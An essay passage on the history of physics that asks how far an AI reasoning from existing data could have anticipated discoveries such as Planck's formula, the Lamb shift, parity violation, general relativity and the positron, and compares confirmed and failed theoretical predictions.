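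At 50 micrometres and 1,500 °C, Wien's formula gives only about 15 per cent of the radiation given by the correct formula. For green light at the same temperature, the two formulas agree to within one part in a million, so measurements of visible light could not have exposed the error.

On 7 October 1900, Rubens visited Max Planck and told him that at long wavelengths the radiation is proportional to temperature. Planck announced a new formula on 19 October. *Blackbody Radiation in Classical Physics* (2017) explains that he found it by interpolating between the long-wavelength data and Wien's formula, using the energy and entropy of an oscillator.

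Thermodynamics requires that dS/dU = 1/T. Let R stand for −1/(d²S/dU²). In modern notation, where k is Boltzmann's constant and h is a new constant, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Wien's formula gives R = hνU/k.
2. The long-wavelength data give U = kT, and therefore R = U²/k.
3. Adding the two gives R = (U² + hνU)/k. The term in U² dominates when U is large, and the other term dominates when U is small, so each formula holds where it had worked.
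4. Integrating gives U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), which is Planck's formula.

Planck did not propose a mechanism until 14 December, when he suggested that oscillators exchange energy with radiation in fixed amounts. This became the starting point of quantum theory, although *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) finds little sign in the literature that it had an immediate impact.

The infrared data showed that Wien's formula was wrong and suggested what to replace it with. A machine that had read widely might have found the replacement without the data. Lord Rayleigh had already published a formula in which the radiation is proportional to temperature at long wavelengths, and the machine could have combined it with Wien's formula that summer. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) reports that Rubens knew of Rayleigh's formula when he visited Planck. Planck did not mention it and may not have read it.

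An AI might have worked out that energy comes in discrete amounts. Classical physics, applied at every wavelength, predicts that the radiation in an oven has infinite energy, which is plainly false. In 1911 and 1912, Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré showed that a finite total requires some kind of discontinuity in the energy. Their argument needed very little data, and someone could have made it earlier.

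But there are many ways to join two formulas. Adding a term proportional to U^1.5 in step 3 would change the middle of the spectrum and leave both ends unchanged. Physicists had to compare the candidates with measurements there, and they also had to measure h. Planck's value was 6.55 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, about 1 per cent below the modern one.

### The Lamb shift

In Paul Dirac's 1928 theory of the electron, two states of the hydrogen atom, labelled 2S½ and 2P½, have exactly the same energy. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford used microwave techniques developed for wartime radar to show that the energies differ. The difference is roughly a millionth of the energy that binds the electron in those states, and corresponds to a frequency of about 1,057 megahertz by the modern measurement.

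Lamb discussed the result at a conference on Shelter Island, near New York, on 2–4 June. *The quest for the proton charge radius* (2021) reports that Hans Bethe calculated a shift of 1,040 megahertz on his way home.

Theorists already suspected that the electron's interaction with the electromagnetic field should alter its energy levels, but their calculations gave infinite answers. Bethe borrowed an idea from Hendrik Kramers, as *New Insights into the Lamb Shift* (2023) notes. A free electron also interacts with the field, and the energy of that interaction is already part of its measured mass. Bethe therefore subtracted the free electron's energy from that of the electron in the atom. What remained still grew without limit as he included higher frequencies, but only slowly, so he stopped at a chosen energy K. The formula in *A new method that automatically regularizes scattering amplitudes*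 (2019) amounts to

shift ≈ 136 MHz × ln(K / 242 eV).

Bethe set K equal to the electron's rest energy, 511,000 electronvolts, which gives a shift of 1,038 megahertz. Setting K to twice that energy, which later theorists also defended, gives 1,132 megahertz. His close agreement with experiment therefore depended partly on his choice of K, though any sensible choice would have given a shift of about the right size.

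Lamb and Retherford's measurement gave theorists a problem and later a way to test their solution, but it supplied almost none of what they needed to solve it. According to *Julian Schwinger*, an account of the American theorist's work, Lamb and Retherford confirmed an effect that physicists had reported before the Second World War, and Schwinger found an error in Sidney Dancoff's pre-war calculation of how the electromagnetic field affects electron scattering. By December 1947 Schwinger had confined the infinities to corrections to the electron's mass and charge.

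An AI could quite plausibly have found Dancoff's mistake in 1939, worked out renormalization and predicted the Lamb shift. The equations already existed, and physicists had measured every constant the prediction required. Of all the cases here, this one needed new data the least. But subtracting one infinite quantity from another is risky, and physicists would have had much less reason to trust the procedure without Lamb's measurement.

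### Parity violation

Until 1957 most physicists assumed that nature obeys *parity* symmetry, meaning that the mirror image of any physical process is also possible. By the mid-1950s they were puzzled by two particles, the theta and the tau, with suspiciously similar masses and lifetimes. The theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three, and a single particle could not do both under parity symmetry. Either they were two particles that were similar by coincidence, or they were one particle whose decay violated parity.

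Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang explored both options. In a paper submitted in June 1956, they pointed out that nobody had tested parity in the weak interaction, the force behind these decays, and they proposed experiments. *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018) describes one of them. An experimenter lines up the spins of radioactive nuclei and counts the electrons emitted at each angle φ to the spin. The number in a given direction is proportional to 1 + α cos φ. A mirror can reverse the spin without reversing the electron's direction, so parity symmetry requires α to be zero.

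Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues did the experiment with cobalt-60, cooled to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and found that more electrons came out against the nuclei's spin than along it. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and a colleague tested another of the proposals, using muon decay, and found α to be about −1/3, which means that twice as many electrons came out in one direction as in the opposite one. Both groups had their results by mid-January 1957.

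It took data to show that parity is violated, because a world that obeys parity symmetry is also consistent, and as far as anyone can tell gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force do obey it. Some excellent theorists reasoned their way to the wrong answer. *Mirror particles and mirror matter* recalls that Lev Landau flatly rejected parity violation because space is mirror symmetric. Kinoshita's *Everyone Makes Mistakes* mentions that Wolfgang Pauli had earlier discarded a theory of the neutrino that became the favourite after the experiments.

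Existing data would not have helped much either. In 1928 Richard Cox and colleagues had reported an odd asymmetry in electrons from radium, which physicists later recognised as a probable sign of parity violation. An AI that had read all the literature might have spotted it, but one unrepeated result with the equipment of the time was weak evidence. Theorists did contribute a short list of experiments that could settle the question. Wu needed only months to settle it, which shows how better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments without removing the need for them.

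### The accelerating expansion

In 1998 two teams of astronomers concluded that the universe's expansion is speeding up. They studied type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose peak brightness is nearly the same once corrected for how quickly they fade. A supernova's apparent brightness therefore gives its distance, and the stretching of its light shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion.

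One team compared 16 distant supernovae with 34 nearby ones and found that the distant ones were 10 to 15 per cent farther away than expected in a universe with little matter and nothing speeding up its expansion. Because brightness falls with the square of distance, they looked about 17 to 24 per cent dimmer than expected. The other team used 42 distant supernovae and reached the same conclusion.

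The simplest explanation is the *cosmological constant*, a term that Einstein added to the equations of general relativity in 1917 and later dropped. The equations are consistent whether the constant is positive, negative or zero. Quantum theory should help predict its value, but simple estimates are as much as 10¹²⁰ times too large. Physicists therefore had to determine the constant from observations.

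Jeremiah Ostriker and Paul Steinhardt argued in 1995 that a positive cosmological constant would better explain several existing measurements, including the ages of the oldest stars and the way galaxies cluster. An AI with the same data might have been more confident than most cosmologists were. But those measurements were uncertain, and the argument combined several of them, so an error in one could have invalidated it. The supernova observations reported in 1998 provided a much more direct test.

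### Superconductivity

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his colleagues in Leiden cooled mercury with liquid helium, which he had been the first to produce, in 1908. At about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, the mercury's electrical resistance suddenly vanished. Some physicists had expected the resistance of metals to fall gradually near absolute zero, and Lord Kelvin had thought it would become infinite, but nobody had predicted a sudden drop to zero. According to National Geographic (2014), the judges who awarded Onnes the Nobel Prize in 1913 seemed most impressed by the liquid helium.

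Superconductivity was discovered in 1911 but not explained until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed that vibrations of the atoms in a metal can make electrons attract one another slightly. The electrons form pairs, and the pairs move together without losing energy. An important clue had come in 1950, when experimenters found that heavier isotopes of the same metal become superconducting at slightly lower temperatures. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so the vibrations had to be involved. But Herbert Fröhlich had arrived at the same idea that year before he heard about the measurements.

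In 1911 nobody could have derived superconductivity from known laws, because quantum mechanics did not exist. By the late 1920s it did, and the equations that govern electrons and atomic nuclei in a metal were essentially complete. After that, the delay in explaining superconductivity was largely due to the thinking required, because the equations are extremely hard to solve for many electrons at once. Even in a simplified model where each atom holds up to two electrons and has four possible states, a hundred atoms have about 10⁶⁰ possible arrangements.

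In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, and within a year other researchers had found a related material that superconducted above 90. Electron pairing through atomic vibrations alone does not seem to explain these materials. Physicists have since measured them in great detail but have not agreed on a theory. They may still lack ideas rather than data, which makes the copper oxides one of the better targets for an AI restricted to existing data. If the AI produced several theories that all fit the data, however, choosing between them would require an experiment.

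### Whether any mind would have needed the data

People needed data partly because of human failings. Dancoff made a mistake, Planck may have missed a paper, and Kepler took years to try an ellipse. A machine might avoid all of these failings, so the fact that humans needed these data does not imply that every mind would.

The implication does hold where the data settled something that logic and earlier evidence had left open, such as the shape of Mars's orbit, the value of h, the asymmetry of the weak interaction or the size of the cosmological constant. A better prior would not remove the need for such data. Richard Feynman recalled offering odds of 50 to 1 that a search for parity violation would find nothing. A wiser theorist might have offered even odds and would have been less surprised by Wu's result, but would still have needed it. That theorist would have had more to learn from the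 experiment than Feynman did, because someone at even odds is more uncertain than someone at 50 to 1.

Hindsight also makes the theorist's job look easier than it was. We now know that joining Rayleigh's formula to Wien's works. In 1900, a machine would also have had to consider whether Wien's formula needed only a small correction or the long-wavelength measurements were faulty, along with many possibilities that have since been forgotten. The results Rubens reported on his visit ruled out many of these in one afternoon.

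A theory that makes one measurement unnecessary usually depends on earlier ones. A machine could have calculated the Lamb shift without Lamb's measurement by starting from Dirac's equation and the quantum theory of light. But physicists believed those theories because they explained decades of measurements of hydrogen and other atoms. Without that evidence, a machine would have had no reason to choose Dirac's equation over many others.

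### Counting discoveries

These cases are a poor guide to how often observation leads, because they were picked as examples of it. To count cases rather than pick examples, Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics assembled 761 major discoveries in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). They include all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science or economics from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries.

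Krauss classified each discovery mainly by the publication that announced it. A discovery counts as using observation if the publication describes collecting observational data, and as using experiment if the researchers conducted one. By these rules, 94 per cent of the discoveries used observation and 75 per cent used experiment. The 6 per cent that used neither include Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes and Feynman's diagrams for calculating how particles interact. Among the Nobel discoveries alone, 95 per cent used observation, 82 per cent used experiment and 5 per cent used neither.

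This is weaker evidence that physics depends on observation than it looks. Three quarters of the Nobel discoveries in the sample are presumably not in physics, and theory plays a smaller part in medicine and chemistry. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Krauss lists energy production in stars as an experimental discovery, but Bethe's 1939 paper on it was a theoretical calculation that used other people's measurements, which is the kind of work an AI could do with existing data.

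Going by the prize-winning publication can also understate the role of experiment. Lee and Yang won the 1957 physics prize for their work on parity, but Wu did not share it, which *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025) calls a mistake and a pity. Lee and Yang's paper contains no new observations, but without an experiment it would have remained a suggestion.

Prizes also favour confirmed work. Penrose published his proof in 1965 and won in 2020, together with two astronomers who had tracked stars around the massive object at the centre of our galaxy. Theorists whose ideas nobody has been able to test rarely win, so a list of prizes contains few discoveries without observational support, however much good theory exists. The counts reflect what people rewarded, and are weak evidence of how far a better theorist could have got with the same data.

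Krauss also concludes that every major discovery required sophisticated methods or instruments. But this category includes mathematics and statistics, so few discoveries could fall outside it. Statistical methods alone account for 62 per cent. A machine in a data centre has plenty of mathematics and statistics but no particle detectors or telescopes.

In a later study, *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) counts 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28 per cent, as methods or tools in their own right, such as the electron microscope and the laser. Krauss also examines ten tools that each contributed to at least four later prizes, and finds that most were cheap to invent. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or under $500 in today's money. So new instruments need not be slow or expensive to build, though the accelerators that particle physicists now want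 are both.

Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traces the origins of more than 350 fields and concludes that how fast new fields open depends mainly on how fast people create new tools. The sample can't support such a strong causal claim because it contains only fields that came into existence, with no comparison group of tools that didn't open a field or of fields that failed for lack of a theory. Tools often depend on theory, too. The laser relies on stimulated emission, which Einstein worked out in 1917, more than forty years before anyone built one.

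To judge what AI could do without new data, it would be more useful to know whether the theory or the observation came first. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, sorts the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 this way. In one type, scientists observe something surprising and then work out what it is. In the other, they predict something and then observe it. Schindler finds that the prizes fit this division and that the two types can form chains. Parity violation is one such chain, in which puzzling decays led to a hypothesis and the hypothesis led to Wu's experiment. Even with this division, we can't tell whether a surprising observation was necessary, because a better theorist might have predicted it.

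### Tool-driven and idea-driven revolutions

The physicist Freeman Dyson similarly distinguished idea-driven scientific revolutions, which explain old things in new ways, from tool-driven ones, which turn up new things that need explaining. In 1997 he counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in the past five hundred years. Besides quantum mechanics, he counted only six major idea-driven ones, which he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he later argued in *Science* that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do.

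If Dyson is right, an AI without new experiments could take part in the rarer kind of scientific revolution, which reinterprets existing observations, but not the more common kind, which begins with new ones. It would not stumble on superconductivity, for example, because that discovery required experiments with liquid helium.

Dyson blamed the historian Thomas Kuhn for the popular belief that ideas drive science. In a talk excerpted by the blogger Rickard, Dyson said that Kuhn had based his account of scientific revolutions on a single example, quantum mechanics. That is unfair. As Schindler recounts, Kuhn also wrote about the discoveries of oxygen and X-rays, and he argued that X-rays changed how physicists used their instruments without overturning a theory.

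A more radical objection is that there are no revolutions to count. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1 per cent of more than 750 major discoveries, and concludes that science mostly accumulates. But scientists can keep a theory and still change their minds about what it means. Engineers still use Newton's law of gravity, but few physicists would deny that general relativity brought an important change in 1915.

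A more serious problem for Dyson's count is that many revolutions depended on both ideas and instruments. He treated quantum mechanics as a prime example of a revolution driven by ideas, yet Planck found his formula after Rubens told him about measurements that required new infrared instruments. In the Copernican revolution, the idea of a Sun-centred system came first, but Copernicus's orbits still used circles, and replacing them took both Tycho's instruments and Kepler's patient work.

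## Cases in which theory ran ahead of observation

Dyson lists Einstein's revolution among those driven by ideas, and general relativity is the strongest evidence that a theorist can run ahead of observation. Einstein developed the theory between 1907 and November 1915 without needing any new measurements, though he did need a good deal of existing physics.

To develop general relativity, Einstein needed the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate under gravity. They do so because a body's *inertial mass*, which measures how strongly it resists being pushed, matches its *gravitational mass*, which measures how strongly gravity pulls it. Newton's pendulum experiments had shown that the two match to within one part in a thousand, and by about 1890 Loránd Eötvös had used a delicate balance to check this to roughly one part in twenty million. Einstein also needed special relativity, which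 he had published in 1905.

### The evidence behind special relativity

Special relativity has two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and light in empty space travels at the same speed c however its source moves. These seem to conflict, since someone chasing a beam of light ought to see it slow down. Einstein reconciled them by accepting that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

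The second postulate came from electrodynamics. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell summarised decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism in equations that give light a single speed. Most physicists took this to be its speed through an *ether* that fills all space. In *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics*, Norton (2004) argues that special relativity could not have arisen before this electrodynamics existed and was inevitable afterwards. Falling objects and planets move too slowly to show that Newton was wrong about time, so a careful physicist in 1800 would have had no reason to doubt him.

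Historians disagree about how much an 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley influenced special relativity. The two men split a beam of light, sent the halves in perpendicular directions and recombined them. If the Earth were moving through an ether, turning the apparatus should have shifted the resulting pattern of bands by 0.4 of a band. They saw less than a twentieth of that shift. Robert Millikan, a colleague of Michelson's, later described special relativity as a generalisation from this experiment. *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012) notes that Einstein gave conflicting accounts of its role. In 1954 he wrote that he couldn't remember whether he had known of it in 1905.

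van Dongen (2009), in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, trusts Einstein's earlier statements more. In a talk at a Chicago school in 1921, Einstein said he had come across Michelson's work as a student. His letters fit this, because in 1899 he read a review article that described it. By the 1950s he was pursuing a mathematical programme that had almost no contact with experiment, and van Dongen thinks this coloured his memory. A 1922 lecture in Kyoto might have settled the question, but only Japanese notes of it survive. Their translators disagree about whether Einstein said that the result had influenced him or that it would have done if he had known it.

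Einstein cited Michelson and Morley in 1907 as support for his first postulate, but *How the Michelson and Morley experiment was reinterpreted by special relativity* (2024) argues that he could have formulated both postulates without their experiment. As Norton points out, their result could not have given him the second postulate, because they would also have seen no shift if light left its source at speed c relative to the source, as a bullet leaves a gun. Einstein explored such theories before he gave them up.

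When the physicist Robert Shankland asked him about this in the early 1950s, Einstein named two older results and, according to *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025), added that "they were enough". One was James Bradley's discovery in the 1720s that the Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars by up to 20 arcseconds. The other was Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in flowing water. Light travels through still water at c/n, where n is about 1.33. Fizeau found that water flowing at speed v in the same direction as the light adds less than half of v to this speed. Special relativity explains this with its rule for combining two speeds, (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). Putting u = c/n gives approximately c/n + v(1 − 1/n²), and for water the factor in brackets is 0.43.

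Who is right hardly affects the question of what AI could do with existing data, because all three results were at least eighteen years old by 1905.

### General relativity, step by step

Einstein first tried to make Newton's gravity obey special relativity. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) recounts that in the resulting theory a body's downward acceleration depended on its sideways speed and internal energy. This contradicted the fact that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, so Einstein dropped the theory.

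In 1907 Einstein started from the fact that all objects fall at the same rate under gravity. If a closed box accelerates through empty space, objects released together from the same height also hit the floor at the same time, because the floor accelerates toward them. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside the box could distinguish this from uniform gravity. This *equivalence principle* let him work out what gravity does by calculating what happens in the box. For example, light crossing the box follows a curved path, so gravity should bend light. By 1911 he had predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 0.85 arcseconds, which astronomers could check.

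In 1912 Einstein built a fuller theory of gravity on the equivalence principle, found that the theory violated conservation of momentum, and fixed it by weakening the principle. Norton thinks mundane requirements like momentum conservation guided Einstein at least as much as his famous principles did.

That summer Einstein began to work with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann on a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Their notebook from that winter contains the equations that Einstein published three years later, on 4 November 1915, and needed only to amend to reach the final ones. *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) reconstructs the mistake that led him to reject them at first. To compare the equations with Newton's law, he had to pick a convenient system of coordinates. He treated this choice as part of the theory, which then seemed to fail for rotating observers.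 In June 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, in what historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory.

Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and the pull of the other planets does not account for all of the rotation. Urbain Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds a century in 1859, and by 1915 astronomers put it at 45, with an uncertainty of 5. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the *Entwurf* theory by calculating how much extra rotation it predicted. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. With the mass corrected, the prediction was 18. Einstein kept quiet about the result and did not abandon the theory, which Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, call perfectly rational.

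What brought the theory down was mostly further thought. In September 1915 Einstein found that its equations did not treat rotation as he had believed, and in October he found a flaw in his argument that no other equations were possible. He presented four papers to the Prussian Academy on consecutive Thursdays in November, and the third contained a new calculation for Mercury. In each revolution the orbit turns by

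ε = 24π³a² / [T²c²(1 − e²)] radians,

where a is half the orbit's long diameter, T is its period and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury a is 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres, T is 88 days and e is 0.206, so ε is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Over the 415 orbits that Mercury completes in a century, this adds up to 43 arcseconds. The formula contains nothing that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer.

The Mercury calculation could not determine the final equations. A week later Einstein added a term that makes no difference in the empty space around the Sun, so the equations give 43 arcseconds with or without it. But the calculation did help him find that term. Janssen and Renn explain that he had been held back by his assumption that space is always flat in a weak, static gravitational field, and that working on Mercury led him to abandon this assumption.

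The evidence Einstein used was all available when he started:

- all bodies fall with the same acceleration;
- the experiments on electricity, magnetism and light that support special relativity;
- the success of Newton's law, which the new theory had to match wherever gravity is weak;
- the conservation of energy and momentum;
- the unexplained part of Mercury's motion, along with the size, shape and period of its orbit.

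A better reasoner could have worked faster from this list. Avoiding the mistake in the notebook would have saved Einstein almost three years. Particle physicists later found a more direct route to Einstein's equations. They start with special relativity, assume a suitable field that carries gravity, and require it to respond to all energy, including its own. Pitts (2016), in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, finds similar themes in Einstein's own work.

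But reasoning would not have been enough without the data on Mercury. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory that also obeyed special relativity, conserved energy and made all bodies fall alike. It was simpler than Einstein's, with one gravitational potential instead of ten. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would rotate backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century. In 1915 physicists could choose between the two theories using a measurement more than fifty years old.

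### Dirac's equation and the positron

General relativity had an anomaly to explain, but no observation called for antimatter when Paul Dirac predicted it in 1931. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* describes this as the only successful fundamental prediction its author knows of that came purely from faith in a theory.

In 1928 Dirac found an equation for the electron that agrees with special relativity. It correctly predicted the electron's spin and magnetism, which earlier theories had to assume. But relativity relates energy E to momentum p and mass m by E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, which allows E to be positive or negative, so Dirac's equation also has solutions with negative energy. Classical physics can ignore these solutions because energy changes smoothly and cannot cross the gap between positive and negative values. In quantum mechanics an electron can jump the gap, and nothing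 would then stop it from falling to lower and lower energies.

To fix this, Dirac supposed that other electrons already fill the negative-energy states. Two electrons cannot share a state, so ordinary electrons cannot fall into them. A gap in this sea of electrons would behave like a positive particle, which Dirac identified in 1930 as the proton. Other theorists refuted this without any new data. Robert Oppenheimer showed that electrons and protons would quickly destroy each other, so hydrogen could not last. Hermann Weyl proved that a gap must have the same mass as an electron, whereas a proton is 1,836 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted a new particle, the anti-electron. *Diagnosing Disagreements* (Cretu, 2019) traces how Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli resisted the idea. *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* describes one of Pauli's arguments,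 that anti-protons would then have to exist too. Experimenters found anti-protons in 1955.

In August 1932 Carl Anderson photographed the track of an anti-electron, or *positron*, as it curved in a magnetic field and passed through 6 mm of lead. According to *Antinuclei in Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2018), the lead cut the particle's energy from 63 to 23 million electronvolts. The track curved more sharply where the particle was slower, which showed its direction of travel and therefore that its charge was positive.

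*Relativistic quantum mechanics and quantum field theory* (2025) notes that Anderson was apparently unaware of Dirac's prediction, so it does not seem to have hastened his discovery of the positron. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie had already photographed similar tracks but had taken them for electrons travelling the other way. If they had believed Dirac, they might have found the positron in their own photographs before Anderson did.

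### How long confirmation took

Most theorists have waited longer than Dirac did for confirmation. The table adds four other predictions from particle and gravitational physics, one from the physics of cold gases, and Neptune. The *neutrino* is a neutral particle that almost never interacts with anything. A *Bose-Einstein condensate* is a gas so cold that most of its atoms share one quantum state. The *Higgs boson* is the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass, and *gravitational waves* are ripples in spacetime.

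| Prediction | Made | Confirmed | Wait | What the test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | August 1846 | September 1846 | 3 weeks | An astronomer willing to look, with a good star chart |
| Positron | 1931 | 1932 | 1 year | A cloud chamber in a strong magnet |
| Starlight bending by 1.7 arcseconds | 1915 | 1919 | 4 years | Peace and a total eclipse |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 years | A nuclear reactor |
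| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 years | A 27 km particle collider |
| Bose-Einstein condensate | 1925 | 1995 | 70 years | Cooling to under a millionth of a degree above absolute zero |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 years | Detecting a change in a 4 km length of under a hundredth of a proton's width |

In most of these cases, physicists were waiting for equipment. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected only about three neutrinos an hour, even beside a reactor that sent around ten trillion through every square centimetre each second. Theory did not specify the mass of the Higgs boson, so experimenters had to search for it across a wide range of energies.

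But theorists caused some of the delay. Einstein wrote a paper in 1936 denying that gravitational waves exist, and dropped the claim after a referee found an error. Physicists then argued into the late 1950s about whether the waves carry energy. A better reasoner could have settled both questions by 1920. Detecting the waves would still have had to wait for lasers, which date from 1960, though the idea behind them was available in 1917. An AI that thought of useful instruments sooner could therefore shorten such delays, but someone would still have to build the instruments.

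A delay in observation also helped Einstein once. In 1914 a German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending of starlight during an eclipse, but the outbreak of war stopped it. Einstein was then still predicting a deflection of 0.85 arcseconds, half the correct value.

### Predictions that failed

A table of confirmed predictions leaves out failed ones, such as the prediction of the planet Vulcan. In 1859 Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune, proposed that a planet or a group of small bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury was disturbing Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and astronomers spent decades looking for the planet.

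In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, like smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that vortices in a frictionless fluid last forever, as atoms seemed to. Rings tied in different knots would be different elements, and their vibrations would explain the colours of light that each element emits. British physicists worked on the theory for about twenty years without deriving a single spectral line. Thomson gave up partly because he could not show that the rings were stable.

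Arthur Eddington, who led one of the 1919 eclipse expeditions, tried to derive the *fine-structure constant*, a pure number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Its reciprocal is about 137.04. In 1929 he argued that it must be exactly 136, the number of independent entries in a symmetrical table with 16 rows and 16 columns (16 × 17 / 2). When measurements indicated a value closer to 137, he revised his argument to add one.

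Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that would combine gravity with electromagnetism. Begun (2015) notes that he also hoped it would resolve puzzles about quantum mechanics, and that he never succeeded. By then he was claiming he had found the equations of general relativity by choosing the most natural mathematics. Janssen and Renn call this claim highly misleading and say it served mainly to justify his later method. In 1915 he had also used conservation laws, an analogy with electromagnetism and the need to agree with Newton. The unified theory had little experimental evidence to constrain it, and it left out the strong and weak forces, which physicists did not identify until the 1930s.

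### Telling good predictions from bad ones in advance

Elegance would not have distinguished these failures from the successes, because vortex atoms were elegant too. The theorist's confidence would not have distinguished them either. In 1952 Einstein wrote to Max Born that his gravitational equations would be convincing even if all three of their classic tests had failed, because they do away with a background that affects everything but that nothing affects. Norton objects that no deeper principle rules out such a background, and that judgments made independently of experience about how theories have to be are "rarely successful".

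A better sign is how much a theory gets right compared with how much its author put into it. General relativity gave the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit with nothing to adjust, and Dirac's equation gave the electron's spin and magnetism. Eddington produced one whole number, 137. Picking it out from the first 256 whole numbers is worth only eight bits of evidence, and he had far more freedom than that in choosing what to count. Hans Bethe and two colleagues made the point in 1931 with a spoof paper, printed in a serious journal, that derived the temperature of absolute zero in degrees Celsius from the same number: −(2 × 137 − 1) = −273.

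Vulcan is a harder case, since inferring an unseen planet from another planet's orbit had just led to Neptune. Astronomers could adjust Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit the data, but they could adjust the alternatives too. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that gravity falling off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2 would explain Mercury's motion, and astronomers needed the Moon's motion to rule this out. Still, Le Verrier realised that a single planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's orbit should have been so bright that people would already have noticed it. A better reasoner in 1859 would therefore have given Vulcan lower odds than Neptune. It could hardly have proposed general relativity instead, because Maxwell had not yet written his equations.

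Dirac's 1931 paper offers a fairer comparison because it introduced isolated magnetic poles, or *monopoles*, as well as antimatter. Dirac showed that if even one monopole exists, all electric charges must be whole multiples of a basic unit, as they appear to be. Nobody has found a monopole in the 95 years since. A careful reader at the time could have seen that Dirac's equation makes little sense without anti-electrons, whereas quantum mechanics merely permits monopoles. But that reader could not have ruled monopoles out, and some later theories that unify the forces predict them.

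Better reasoning could therefore have ruled out the *Entwurf* theory, Eddington's number and probably vortex atoms without an experiment, because their faults were internal. It would have helped much less with an idea that is consistent and fits the data but is false.

### What Galileo could have found in 1611

Einstein's lost years raise the question of how much physics has lain unnoticed in existing data. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, suggests that there was a lot. By 1611 Galileo had discovered the law of falling bodies and the moons of Jupiter, and Gorelik argues that he could have continued as follows:

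1. Imagine throwing a stone sideways from a mountain so fast that the ground curves away as quickly as the stone falls. The stone will circle the Earth at a speed of √(gR), or about 8 km per second, where R is the Earth's radius.
2. Apply the same formula to the Moon, which is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre. It gives about 60 km per second, but the Moon really moves at about 1.
3. Calculate how weak gravity would have to be at the Moon to give the right speed. The answer is about 3,600 times weaker than on the ground, and 3,600 is 60 squared.
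4. Test this inverse-square law on Jupiter's moons and on the planets. Within each family, R³/T² should be the same for every member, where R is now the radius of the orbit and T is its period. It is.

According to *Bringing The Apple to the Moon* (2019), Newton was convinced by the match between 60, the Moon's distance in Earth radii, and 3,600, the factor by which the Earth's gravity is weaker at that distance. Gorelik's steps need only simple mathematics, but he uses modern numbers, and Galileo's were less accurate. We know some of Galileo's numbers because he calculated how long the Moon would take to fall to the Earth. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) reports that he assumed gravity is as strong at the Moon as on the ground and got 3 hours, 22 minutes and 4 seconds. The true figure is almost five days, which is closer to the six days given by the scholar he was trying to correct.

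In that calculation, Galileo had a body falling 100 cubits in 5 seconds, about half the true acceleration, and he placed the Moon 56 Earth radii away. With those figures, step 3 makes gravity at the Moon about 1,900 times weaker, whereas an inverse-square law would make it 56 squared, or 3,136, times weaker, so he could easily have missed the pattern. To see it, he would have needed a better measurement of falling bodies, which was a cheap experiment even then.

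Gorelik adds that Galileo could have worked out that the Sun's pull is about 300,000 times the Earth's at the same distance. But astronomers in 1611 put the Sun at about a twentieth of its true distance, and the calculation cubes that distance, so Galileo would have got about 45. A good value for the Sun's distance came only in the 1670s, partly from Richer's observations of Mars in Cayenne.

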